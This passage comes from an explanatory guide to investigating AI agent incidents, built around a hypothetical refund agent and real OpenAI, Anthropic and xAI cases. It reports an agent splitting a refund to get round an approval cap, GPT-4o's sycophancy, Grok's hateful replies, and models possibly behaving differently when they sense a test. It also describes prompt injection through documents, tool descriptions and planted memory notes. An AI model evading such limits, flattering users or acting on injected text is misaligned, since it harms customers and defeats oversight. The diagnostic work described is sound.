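Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes the varying order to changes in the size of the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together. The low-level routines, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for batches of different sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The refund agent's output can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the model at that moment. Many engineers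 had assumed that the order varied because thousands of processor cores finish at unpredictable times. The paper rejects this explanation because the same matrix multiplication, repeated on the same graphics processor, gives exactly the same result each time.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and 8 continuing "New York City". When the team replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the replacement kernels raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to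 55, or to 42 after some improvement.

In an agent, one different token can change a tool call, and the tool's reply then changes everything after it. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured this on 80 multi-step tool-use tasks, at temperature zero and with one request at a time to rule out batching effects. The remaining source of variation was the cache, which servers use to avoid repeating calculations when an agent resends its whole conversation at each step. With the cache off, repeated runs matched exactly in all ten configurations. With it on, 37.4% of tasks differed from the uncached run for one model stored at 16 bits per weight, and 82.5% for the same model compressed to about four bits. On a set of school mathematics problems, the differences turned some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

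*Vosti* (2026) argues that exact repetition requires control of the scheduler and the cache as well as the kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request that needed determinism could cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%, and suggests this may be why operators use deterministic inference mostly for debugging and verification. However, *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of each batch instead of replacing all the kernels, and reports 15% to 324% more output per second than the earlier approach.

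The kitchen shop rents its model, so it can choose these settings only if the AI company offers them, but it can manage without them. A repeatable replay is useful for stepping through one run, but it shows only one of the outputs the model could have produced. If the model is close to a tie between refunding and refusing, an extra space in the prompt might reverse the answer, and an engineer who compared two repeatable runs could mistake this for a real effect. To measure how often something happens, she has to let the output vary across many runs and count the results.

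### The replay procedure

The split refund, in which the agent refunded $340 for a damaged mixer in two payments, is a good test case because a recent change might explain it. Suppose that in the weeks before the refund, the alias "latest" moved to a new model version on 10 February, and on 24 February someone added a sentence to the system prompt telling the agent to resolve each request in one conversation whenever possible.

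1. **Freeze the record.** The engineers make a read-only copy of the fields that the harness stored for the run. They replace the alias with dated model identifiers and set the simulated clock to the day of the incident, since the 30-day rule depends on the date.
2. **Define failure in code.** Here a run fails if its refunds on one order total more than $200 without approval by staff. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, prefers such rules to a model that judges the outcome, because the judge makes errors of its own.
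3. **Simulate the tools.** Recorded tool results are not enough, because a replay may look up something that the original run did not. The engineers need a copy of the order database as it stood that day, a refund tool that applies the cap but pays nobody, and an email tool that only saves messages. The replay should hold no live tokens, and a firewall should block every address except the model's. A prompt that describes the environment as offline is no substitute, as Anthropic's break-ins of April 2026 showed.
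4. **Check the simulation.** The engineers feed the recorded tool calls into it and compare every result with the original.
5. **Confirm that the behaviour recurs.** They replay the case with nothing changed. If 200 runs produce no split refund, something is missing from the record or the behaviour is rare, and there is no point in swapping factors yet.
6. **Swap one factor at a time.** After each test they return to the settings of the incident. They also mix the runs of different settings, so that a busy hour at the AI company affects all of them equally.
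7. **Repeat the strongest result on new runs.** If the engineers test ten harmless factors, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%.

For the fourth step, Pakhomov and Nijkamp show that a plausible check can miss an error. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tool calls failed at random, and continued from each state with a fixed program instead of a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The snapshots did not include the position in the random sequence that decided which calls would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched. The final outcome was the same in every case, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem. At the shop, the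 engineers should compare the replay with the original trace, not just with another replay.

Where a replay starts depends on the factor being tested. The model version and the system prompt affect every step, so those replays begin with the customer's first message. A document affects only the steps after it arrives, so the engineers can keep the earlier steps as recorded. Deleting a document's text also shortens the context, which could itself affect the result. To control for this, Pakhomov and Nijkamp list a placebo, which is harmless text of the same length. To test the white text in the return form, the shop could replace it with an equally long white sentence about packaging.

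tianpan.co's *The Vanishing Blame Problem in AI Incident Post-Mortems*, a practitioner's blog post, recommends the same kind of swap for the model version, the prompt and the collection of documents that the agent searches. It complains that teams blame the model by default because nobody can disprove the claim. The post offers no data on how well its method works, but its advice to rule out the other layers before blaming the model is sensible.

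### Two changes tested together

Swapping one factor at a time from the settings of the incident leaves out one combination, in which both factors have their old values. With two suspects it is easy to run all four. Suppose the engineers replay the mixer case 200 times for each and get these results:

| Model | Prompt | Split refunds in 200 runs | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
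| Old | Old | 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| New | Old | 2 | 1.0% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| Old | New | 3 | 1.5% | 0.5% to 4.3% |
| New | New | 24 | 12.0% | 8.2% to 17.2% |

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated experiments. These intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better for small counts than the usual textbook one.

Neither change alone explains the result. The true rate is unlikely to be above 3.6% with only the new model, or above 4.3% with only the new prompt. Both limits are well below 8.2%, the bottom of the interval for the two together. If the changes added their separate effects to the original rate, the engineers would expect 0.5% + 0.5% + 1.0% = 2%, or 4 split refunds in 200 runs. They saw 24, or 12%, which is 10 percentage points higher than expected, with an interval of roughly 5 to 15 points.

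Both changes are still causes under the definition, which holds everything else as it was in the incident. Restoring the old model cuts the rate from 12% to 1.5%, and restoring the old prompt cuts it to 1.0%. An engineer who tested only one of these changes would see a large drop and might conclude that it was the whole explanation. Someone who started from the old settings and added one change at a time would see almost no effect from either.

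The table does not show that the new model is harmless with the old prompt, because one failure against two is far too few to compare. It also doesn't show whether each change multiplies the effect of the other. Multiplication would predict about 6 split refunds (0.5% × 2 × 3 = 3%), but that prediction is based on only six failures in the first three rows and could be wrong by a factor of ten. The shop can restore the old prompt that afternoon without answering these questions, while it decides what to do about the model.

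### How many replays are enough

The number of runs depends mainly on how small a difference the engineers need to detect. To compare two rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, each setting needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

runs. The value 1.96 allows a 5% chance of finding a difference that does not exist, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does.

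| Rates to tell apart | Runs per setting |
|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | About 280 |
| 1% and 3% | About 760 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.5% and 1% | About 4,700 |

In the mixer case, 200 runs per setting were enough only because the effect was large. If the new model alone doubled the rate from 0.5% to 1%, the engineers would need about 4,700 runs per setting for a good chance of detecting the increase.

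A fix needs its own test. Suppose the engineers delete the new sentence from the prompt and see no split refunds in the next 24 replays. At the old rate of 12%, that would happen less than 5% of the time (0.88^24), so the rate has probably fallen, but it could still be 5%. When *n* runs produce no failures, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. Zero failures in 300 runs puts the limit at about 1%, since a true rate of 1% would give 300 clean runs only 4.9% of the time (0.99^300). One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To lower it to 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 clean runs.

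Whether a limit of 1% is low enough depends on how much harm each failure does and how many requests the agent handles. If the shop receives 500 requests a year above the cap, 1% could mean five split refunds, which staff can probably catch in the nightly comparison of records. The same limit would be far too high for an agent that can delete a customer's data.

All 300 runs also involve one customer and one mixer. A different request might lead the model to split an order even if this one does not, so the engineers should also replay other requests above the cap, including some written to provoke a split. A harness check on the order's total would need only a few exact tests.

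### Experiments on replaying failed runs

Canale and Soulis used replay to test whether language models can diagnose failures. Their simulated shop has tasks similar to the refund agent's, such as working out what a customer is owed for late deliveries when one of the policy documents is out of date. The failed runs had a median length of 59 steps. A diagnosing model read each run in full and named one step and one replacement action. The software restored the environment to the moment before that step, made the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. It then repeated this with the agent's own action as a placebo, and subtracted the placebo's success rate from the replacement's.

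The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, and the weakest, Claude Haiku 5.5, raised it by 32.3. None of the differences between models was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest effort setting. Every model failed to repair the same 5 of the 62 failures. These results are encouraging for investigators, but they can't be compared directly with the low accuracy of earlier methods, because those methods had to match a step that people had marked.

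In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43 of 44. Seven models proposed a better email at that step, and all five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five with the placebo. Another model changed the refund amount one step earlier. None of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the placebo, so its correction made matters worse. A person reading the transcript might have found both diagnoses plausible.

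The diagnoses were also unstable. When Canale and Soulis asked one model about the same failures a second time, it chose the same step for only 74% of them. They warn that a repair can work without addressing the earliest cause. Passing the customer to staff just before the second $170 payment would prevent the failure in the mixer run, but the prompt that encouraged the split would remain.

Replay can also make a harmless early step appear to matter. Shah shows this with a support agent that received an injected refund instruction. His system goes back to one step, has the model decide again from there, and counts how often the bad refund recurs. A new decision at step 2 also leads to new decisions at steps 3 and 4, which can change the outcome even if step 2 was harmless. He therefore chooses the latest step at which a new decision still makes a detectable difference. In his example, this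 is the decision to refund, one step before the tool call that paid the money. The method found the right step in his tests, but he tested it only on small artificial systems whose causes he had planted himself, and real runs are longer and messier.

Replay can also show whether the source of a text matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or saved memory. Models openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they were presented this way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed several replay methods and found none that reported a measured rate of agreement between a restored run and the original. The results may well be right, but without that rate readers can't tell how faithful the replays were.

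### What replay cannot settle

The model version may no longer be available, because AI companies retire old versions and a customer that rents a model has no copy of the weights. A replay on the successor helps the customer decide whether to keep using it, but is weak evidence about the incident. The developer can avoid this problem by keeping the weights and the environment, as the October practices call for. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop wanted supplier contracts to include commitments about evidence. The shop could ask for a year's access to a retired version, for investigations only. Even a version still available under the same identifier may behave differently than it did in March, and checking that takes separate tests.

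If the harness shortened the conversation before the refund and did not log the shortened text, the engineers can only guess what the model read. They can replay the incident with several reconstructions of that text. If the split refund recurs at a similar rate in all of them, the gap in the log probably doesn't matter. If it recurs in only one, they know which missing detail to look for, but not whether the original context contained it.

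The model may produce different output in a replay if its context looks like a test. For example, every tool in a simulation might reply within a few milliseconds, or every customer might be called Test User. The engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the recorded names, dates and delays. They can also search the model's reasoning text for mentions of a test, although finding none is weak evidence that the model didn't treat the replay as one. A better check is to compare how often the behavior occurs in live use and in replays. If about 12% of similar requests led to split refunds in live use but none of 200 replays did, the simulation differs from the live system in some way that matters, and swapping factors inside it could give a misleading answer.

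Finally, some conditions are too rare to recur in a practical number of replays. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 runs needs about 30,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and far more for a comparison. Starting just before the decisive step makes each replay shorter. It also makes the behaviour more frequent if the rare event, such as a lost reply from the payment system, happened before that point. The engineers can also force the rare event in the simulation and see what the agent does next. If the behaviour still doesn't recur, they can leave the model's part unexplained and test the refund tool directly. If the tool pays two $170 refunds on one order when an engineer sends the calls by hand, it has a fault that the shop can repair that day.

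## When the model version is the cause

If bad refunds at the kitchen shop began soon after 10 February, when the "latest" alias switched to a new model version, its engineers will probably say that "the model changed". People use that phrase for at least four events, and each needs a different fix.

The AI company may have trained the model further and released new weights. It may have pointed an alias at another version, so customers get different weights without asking for them. It may be running the same weights with different settings, such as a lower *reasoning effort*, so the model writes less text to work through a problem before it answers. Or the weights and settings may be unchanged, and a fault in the serving stack may be producing the wrong output.

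### Signs of each change

| What changed | When the trouble starts | Who has it | With the old prompt | With the old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | During the release, which may take a day or more | Everyone who gets the new version, often on unrelated tasks | Persists | Disappears |
| Alias moved | When the alias moves | Customers who use the alias, but not those who request the earlier version by its dated identifier | Persists | Disappears |
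| Settings | When someone changes a default or the harness's own settings | Every run with the new setting | Persists | May persist until someone restores the setting |
| Fault in the serving stack | After an update to the servers or a shift in traffic | A share of requests, often on one type of hardware or one cloud service | Persists | Depends on whether the old version runs on the faulty servers |

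A moved alias is easy to spot if the harness stored the identifier of the model that answered each request. Without that record, the shop may never find out. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine AI companies that offer API access to their own models. All nine have dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list of the version each alias currently points to. DeepSeek has offered the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has pointed it to several versions in that time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

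If an agent calls a model by a fixed identifier, the incident can't come from an alias that now points to a different version, but the settings and servers behind the identifier can still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared one model's answers in June and August under the same fixed identifier. One component of the bias had halved and another had not changed, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. The paper advises researchers to record the date of each test as well as the model's name.

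The signs in the table can mislead when two changes interact. In the mixer case, split refunds became common only with the new model and the new prompt together. The jump would therefore have come in late February, when someone edited the prompt, two weeks after the alias moved. The date a problem starts shows which change came last, but an earlier change may have been just as necessary.

It is also hard for the shop, as a single customer of the AI company, to tell how widespread the problem is. It can check whether answers on unrelated subjects, such as delivery times, changed on the same day, and whether the company's other customers report anything similar. If it finds neither, new weights are less likely to be the cause but still possible, since a new version may differ noticeably on only a few kinds of request.

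### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

The shop's harness sends requests to the AI company through an interface called an API. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine companies they examined publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model behind its API is the one described in its safety documents. Six of the nine also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage such checks. Customers therefore have to rely on the model's output to check which model they are using.

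An early study of how model versions differ, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in 2023, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. Critics usually object that this measure confuses changed behaviour with lost ability, because correct code also fails to run if the model puts formatting marks or a sentence of explanation around it. A harness that expects bare code will break in either case, but an engineer can repair it in minutes if only the format has changed.

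*Test Before You Deploy* also says, mistakenly, that the fall happened without any version change. The 2023 study compared explicitly different versions, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), so it is not evidence of silent changes. The study did include the kind of baseline that any test for a changed model needs. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the researchers also repeated questions to an unchanged version, and reported rates of conflicting answers of 2.8% and 7.0%.

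Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built the baseline into a statistical test that compares two samples of output. The shop could use it like this:

1. In March, send 25 fixed prompts to the API ten times each and keep the replies.
2. In April, do the same with the same settings.
3. Take pairs of replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. Average the counts for pairs of March replies (*M*), for pairs of April replies (*A*), and for pairs with one reply from each month (*B*).
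4. Calculate *M* + *A* − 2*B*. If nothing has changed, a March reply resembles an April reply as closely as it resembles another March reply, so the result is near zero.
5. Shuffle the replies between the two months at random, many times, and recalculate. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result at least as large as the real one, conclude that the output has changed.

Suppose the replies are 50 tokens long. On average, two March replies match at 30 positions, two April replies at 31, and a March and an April reply at 22. The result is 30 + 31 − (2 × 22) = 17. Randomly shuffling the replies between the two months would almost always give a result much closer to zero, so the shop could be fairly sure of a change.

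With ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4%. The changes included watermarked output and weights stored with fewer bits. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 *endpoints* (an endpoint is one model as served by one company), at less than a dollar per test. The companies claimed that each endpoint served one of four open Llama models, but 11 gave output that differed from that of the weights Meta had published. Some differed by about as much as a different model would.

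### Cheaper tests from 2025 and 2026

At a dollar per test, hourly checks become expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cut the cost by using *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Some APIs return the highest few with the reply. The test sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and repeats this several times. It then compares each candidate token's average log probability with its average from an earlier round.

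The researchers tried the log-probability test on deliberate changes to open models, some as small as a single step of extra training. Given one changed and one unchanged model, the test gave the changed one the higher score about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, instead of $146. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI providers, returned log probabilities.

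Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three of the 37 affected open-weight models, which several companies host, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers had asked several providers to confirm earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these said it made changes regularly.

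*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs no log probabilities. The test uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied at temperature zero. These near-ties make replays hard to repeat, but they help detect changes because even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. If a prompt used to produce two different first tokens and now always produces the same one, something has probably changed. Three replies to one prompt are not enough to show this, since two equally likely tokens would give three identical replies a quarter of the time. With three replies to each of five such prompts, the chance of getting identical replies on all five is only about 0.1% (0.25^5).

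The researchers used this method to check 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed one of them, showing that on 29 January 2026 Together AI had redirected requests for a specific Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. A customer who requested the original model by its specific name, rather than an alias, would still have received the other model.

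These tests detect that output has changed, but they can't identify which of the four changes caused it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with the dated version gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as evaluator, which found a strong effect in all eight runs in May 2026 and none in eight identical runs in June. The paper goes further than its evidence when it calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation. The difference is too large to be chance, but a changed default setting or a fault in the serving stack could also have produced it, and OpenAI has not confirmed any of these causes.

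Text can also change because a provider adds its own system prompt to each request. *AgentProv* (2026) found that such prompts cause text-based tests to flag honest providers for swapping models. The paper instead compares which tool calls the model makes in prepared situations. This suits the refund agent, since the shop cares more about whether the model outputs a refund call than how it words an apology.

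A change may also affect only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a method for estimating the share of traffic that a gateway sends to another model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test based on facts that a model barely knows, including errors it makes repeatedly. In simulations, the test had a 95% chance of detecting a substitution that affected as little as 15% of requests. It detected all 155 complete substitutions and raised no false alarms on 16 unchanged endpoints. It also flagged 7 of 28 endpoints in the field, but some of those could be false alarms, because finding none in 16 unchanged endpoints is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 17%.

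All of these tests need a baseline. For a rented model, the baseline has to be output from before the incident, because the shop has no copy of the weights. The shop could collect this output by running a fixed set of prompts every week and storing the replies. With a 5% threshold, weekly tests would produce two or three false alarms a year, so a 1% threshold would be more practical.

### New weights: OpenAI's GPT-4o update

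On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

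The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks they together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results. The user trial was a poor safeguard because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to win approval will tend to do well on those.

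By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable, and the prompt change contained the incident in the meantime.

The timing and the company's decision to restore the old version both suggest that the new weights caused the trouble. Changing the prompt still helped, so investigators can't conclude that a prompt was at fault just because changing it worked.

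It is less certain which part of the training was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results from models trained without one of the changes. The rollback removed all of the changes at once, so it can't separate their effects. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and says problems with a model's behaviour can now block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression.

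### Same weights, faulty servers: Anthropic in 2025

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the company's serving stack that overlapped in time.

The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer contexts and got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between its servers misrouted many more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. After one misrouted request, later ones in the same conversation were likely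 to go to the wrong servers too, so some people had constant trouble while others had none.

The second, introduced on 25 August, was a wrong setting on one type of processor. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A few users who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, or obvious syntax errors in code.

The third came from new code for choosing tokens, which Anthropic deployed at about the same time. Parts of the system had been calculating probabilities at different levels of precision, so they could get different results for which token was most likely, and the system sometimes dropped that token from the choice. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens.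 The shortcut returned completely wrong results with certain batch sizes, and the bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

| Fault | Models affected | Period | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August | Fix deployed from 4 September, complete on 18 September |
| Wrong setting on one type of processor | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 August | Rolled back on 2 September |
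| Bug in choosing tokens | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August | Rolled back from 4 to 12 September; later replaced with an exact method |

Anthropic gives several reasons for the slow diagnosis. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's change in traffic.

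Repeating a request would not have helped much early on. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, an engineer who sends the same request 50 times has a 67% chance of never reaching it (0.992^50). The chance is higher in one continuous conversation, because later requests tend to go to the same server as the first. That 0.8% rate is also far below the 15% at which Fang and colleagues' test becomes reliable.

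For a customer like the shop, the trace would have shown the same dated identifier, prompt and settings throughout. The most useful comparison would have been to send the same requests to the same version through a different cloud service, because the wrong processor setting affected only Anthropic's own API and misrouting never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service. This comparison works only while the fault is present. A shop that investigated in October would have found nothing wrong on any platform, and would have had to compare the dates of its bad runs with those in Anthropic's report and September status notices.

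### Claude Code in 2026: users suspected the model

In March and April 2026 many users again complained that Claude had become worse, particularly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* names three causes, none of which was a change to the weights or a fault in the servers that ran the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of reasoning could make the program look frozen. In its tests, the change made answers only slightly worse and much faster. Users found the agent less intelligent, but most left the setting at medium. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April.

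On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug in the Claude Code harness. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. To make it faster and cheaper for users to resume an idle session, Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, the harness deleted it on every later turn of that session. The agent became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool calls. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated internal experiments hid it from staff, so engineers needed more than a week to find it. They fixed it on 10 April.

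The last cause was a line Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April that limited the length of the model's replies. During the investigation, a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Of the three, only the lower reasoning effort is one of the four changes people call "the model changed". The others were faults in the harness and the prompt. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, concluded that the complaints were real but the models were not the cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied widely with the date and the features people used. We would expect such variation from three separate changes, and it makes a single new set of weights a less likely cause.

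These accounts rest on Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't inspect. But Anthropic says its API was unaffected, so users could have tested part of the explanation at the time by running the same programming task on the same model directly through the API, with reasoning effort set to high. If the results were good there and poor in Claude Code, the model's weights were probably not the problem.

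The prompt change would have been especially easy to mistake for a model problem, because Anthropic released it on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. A user who switched to it that day and got worse code would naturally have blamed the new weights. However, the older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, also got worse in Claude Code from that date, which suggests the new weights weren't the cause.

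## When the prompt is the cause

Anthropic could quickly remove the length limit from Claude Code's system prompt because it had written the line itself. But a model's input also includes a lot of other text, much of it from people outside the company that runs the agent. If an engineer at the kitchen shop says "it was the prompt", she could mean the shop's own instruction, a customer's unclear request, or a sentence that a stranger hid in a return form.

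### Who wrote the text and what signs it leaves

| Cause | Who could have prevented it | When and where it appears | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator edited an instruction | Whoever approves prompt changes | From a prompt release, in every run the instruction applies to | Restoring the old prompt |
| Two instructions conflict | Whoever approves prompt changes | From the arrival of the second instruction, where both apply | Removing one, or saying which takes priority |
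| The harness assembled the prompt wrongly | The engineers who maintain the harness | From a software release, while the prompt file looks unchanged | Restoring the old harness |
| The user's request was ambiguous | The operator, by having the agent ask; sometimes the user | At any time, in scattered runs with similar wording | Rewording the request |
| A document or web page contained an injection | The operator, by limiting what such text can lead to; sometimes the site that hosts it | Only in runs that read that source | Removing the text |
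| A tool's description contained an injection | The tool's supplier; the operator, by reviewing updates | From a tool update, in runs that load the tool, even if they never call it | Removing the description |
| The agent's memory contained a planted note | The operator, by checking what the agent saves | Possibly weeks later, in runs that read the note | Deleting the note and anything copied from it |

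The table leaves out the attacker, who is to blame for an injection but won't help fix it. Dehghantanha points out that the attacker may never use the agent. A website owner can plant text and wait for someone else's agent to read it. An outsider can also change the operator's own instructions, as happened with the coding assistant Amazon Q in 2025.

Two sensible instructions can conflict. If the shop's prompt tells the agent to pass large refunds to staff and also to resolve every request in one conversation, the agent can't follow both when a customer asks for a $340 refund. An assembly fault is harder to see because the prompt file itself is correct. For example, the harness might drop the returns rule when a conversation gets long. Engineers can find this fault only by comparing the file with the full context that the harness stored.

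Ezell and colleagues contrast an ambiguous request, "produce a concise summary", which people can interpret differently, with a request for three sentences. A customer who tells the shop to "sort out" her order could likewise want a refund or a new kettle. The shop should have the agent ask her which she wants, since she can't know what the agent is able to do. The question "What do you think?" caused a problem in July 2025 for Grok 4, a model from xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), users who asked it sometimes got an answer based on Musk's own posts, because the model inferred that it should agree with him or the company. xAI changed the system prompt to correct this.

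A harmful output rarely shows where the text that caused it came from. CoSAI summarises experiments in which researchers biased ChatGPT's answers through three routes. Hidden text in an uploaded paper led to a favourable peer review, a web page led to a recommendation for an invented product, and instructions in a custom assistant's settings made it keep recommending one brand of shoes.

Investigators can narrow the search by comparing the sources that bad and good runs read. Suppose 12 of a shop's 2,000 runs last week ended in an unauthorised refund. All 12 had read the returns policy, but so had the other 1,988, so that doesn't narrow the search. All 12 had also read a supplier's page about a mixer, which only 40 runs read that week. Unauthorised refunds occurred in 30% of the runs that read the page and in none of the others. This is good reason to suspect the page, but something else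 about mixer customers could explain the pattern, and only a replay without the page's text can settle it.

### xAI's unauthorised prompt edit in May 2025

xAI also runs an automated Grok account that replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. In mid-May 2025 this account began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had changed the account's prompt without authorisation at about 3.15 am Pacific time on 14 May, instructing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI normally reviews changes to prompts, but this person had got round the review. The company reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

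The symptoms fit this explanation well. These replies turned up in threads on many subjects, which suggests the cause was in text given to every run. A planted post would have affected only the threads that contained it. New weights could also have affected many threads, but they would be unlikely to produce one narrow topic so suddenly, and reversing a prompt change would not have removed the topic.

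VentureBeat notes that xAI did not disclose who made the change, its exact wording or how it got past the review. When users asked Grok, its reply attributed the change to a "rogue employee". That reply is weak evidence because the model could have based it on xAI's statement or users' posts.

xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publication lets outsiders compare the date of a change with the start of a problem, but only if the published file matches what the model reads.

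### Removal testing after Grok's July incident

Less than two months later, the same account posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. An update to code upstream of the account had added old instructions to the prompt at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning and disabled the account that afternoon, after the update had been live for 16 hours.

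The fault was in how the prompt was assembled, so a careful review of the main prompt file might have missed it. xAI said the cause was independent of the language model and that its other services using Grok models were unaffected. If those services were unaffected, the weights are a less likely cause, because a fault there would probably have shown up in them too.

The added text had eleven instructions. xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find out which of them mattered. An *ablation* removes one part of a system to see what changes. xAI blamed three instructions, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, the instruction about tone led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread even when they were hateful.

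The harmful replies therefore had at least two causes. Hateful posts triggered them, and the added lines were a contributing condition that xAI could remove. Musk focused on the users' part in the same events when he said at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

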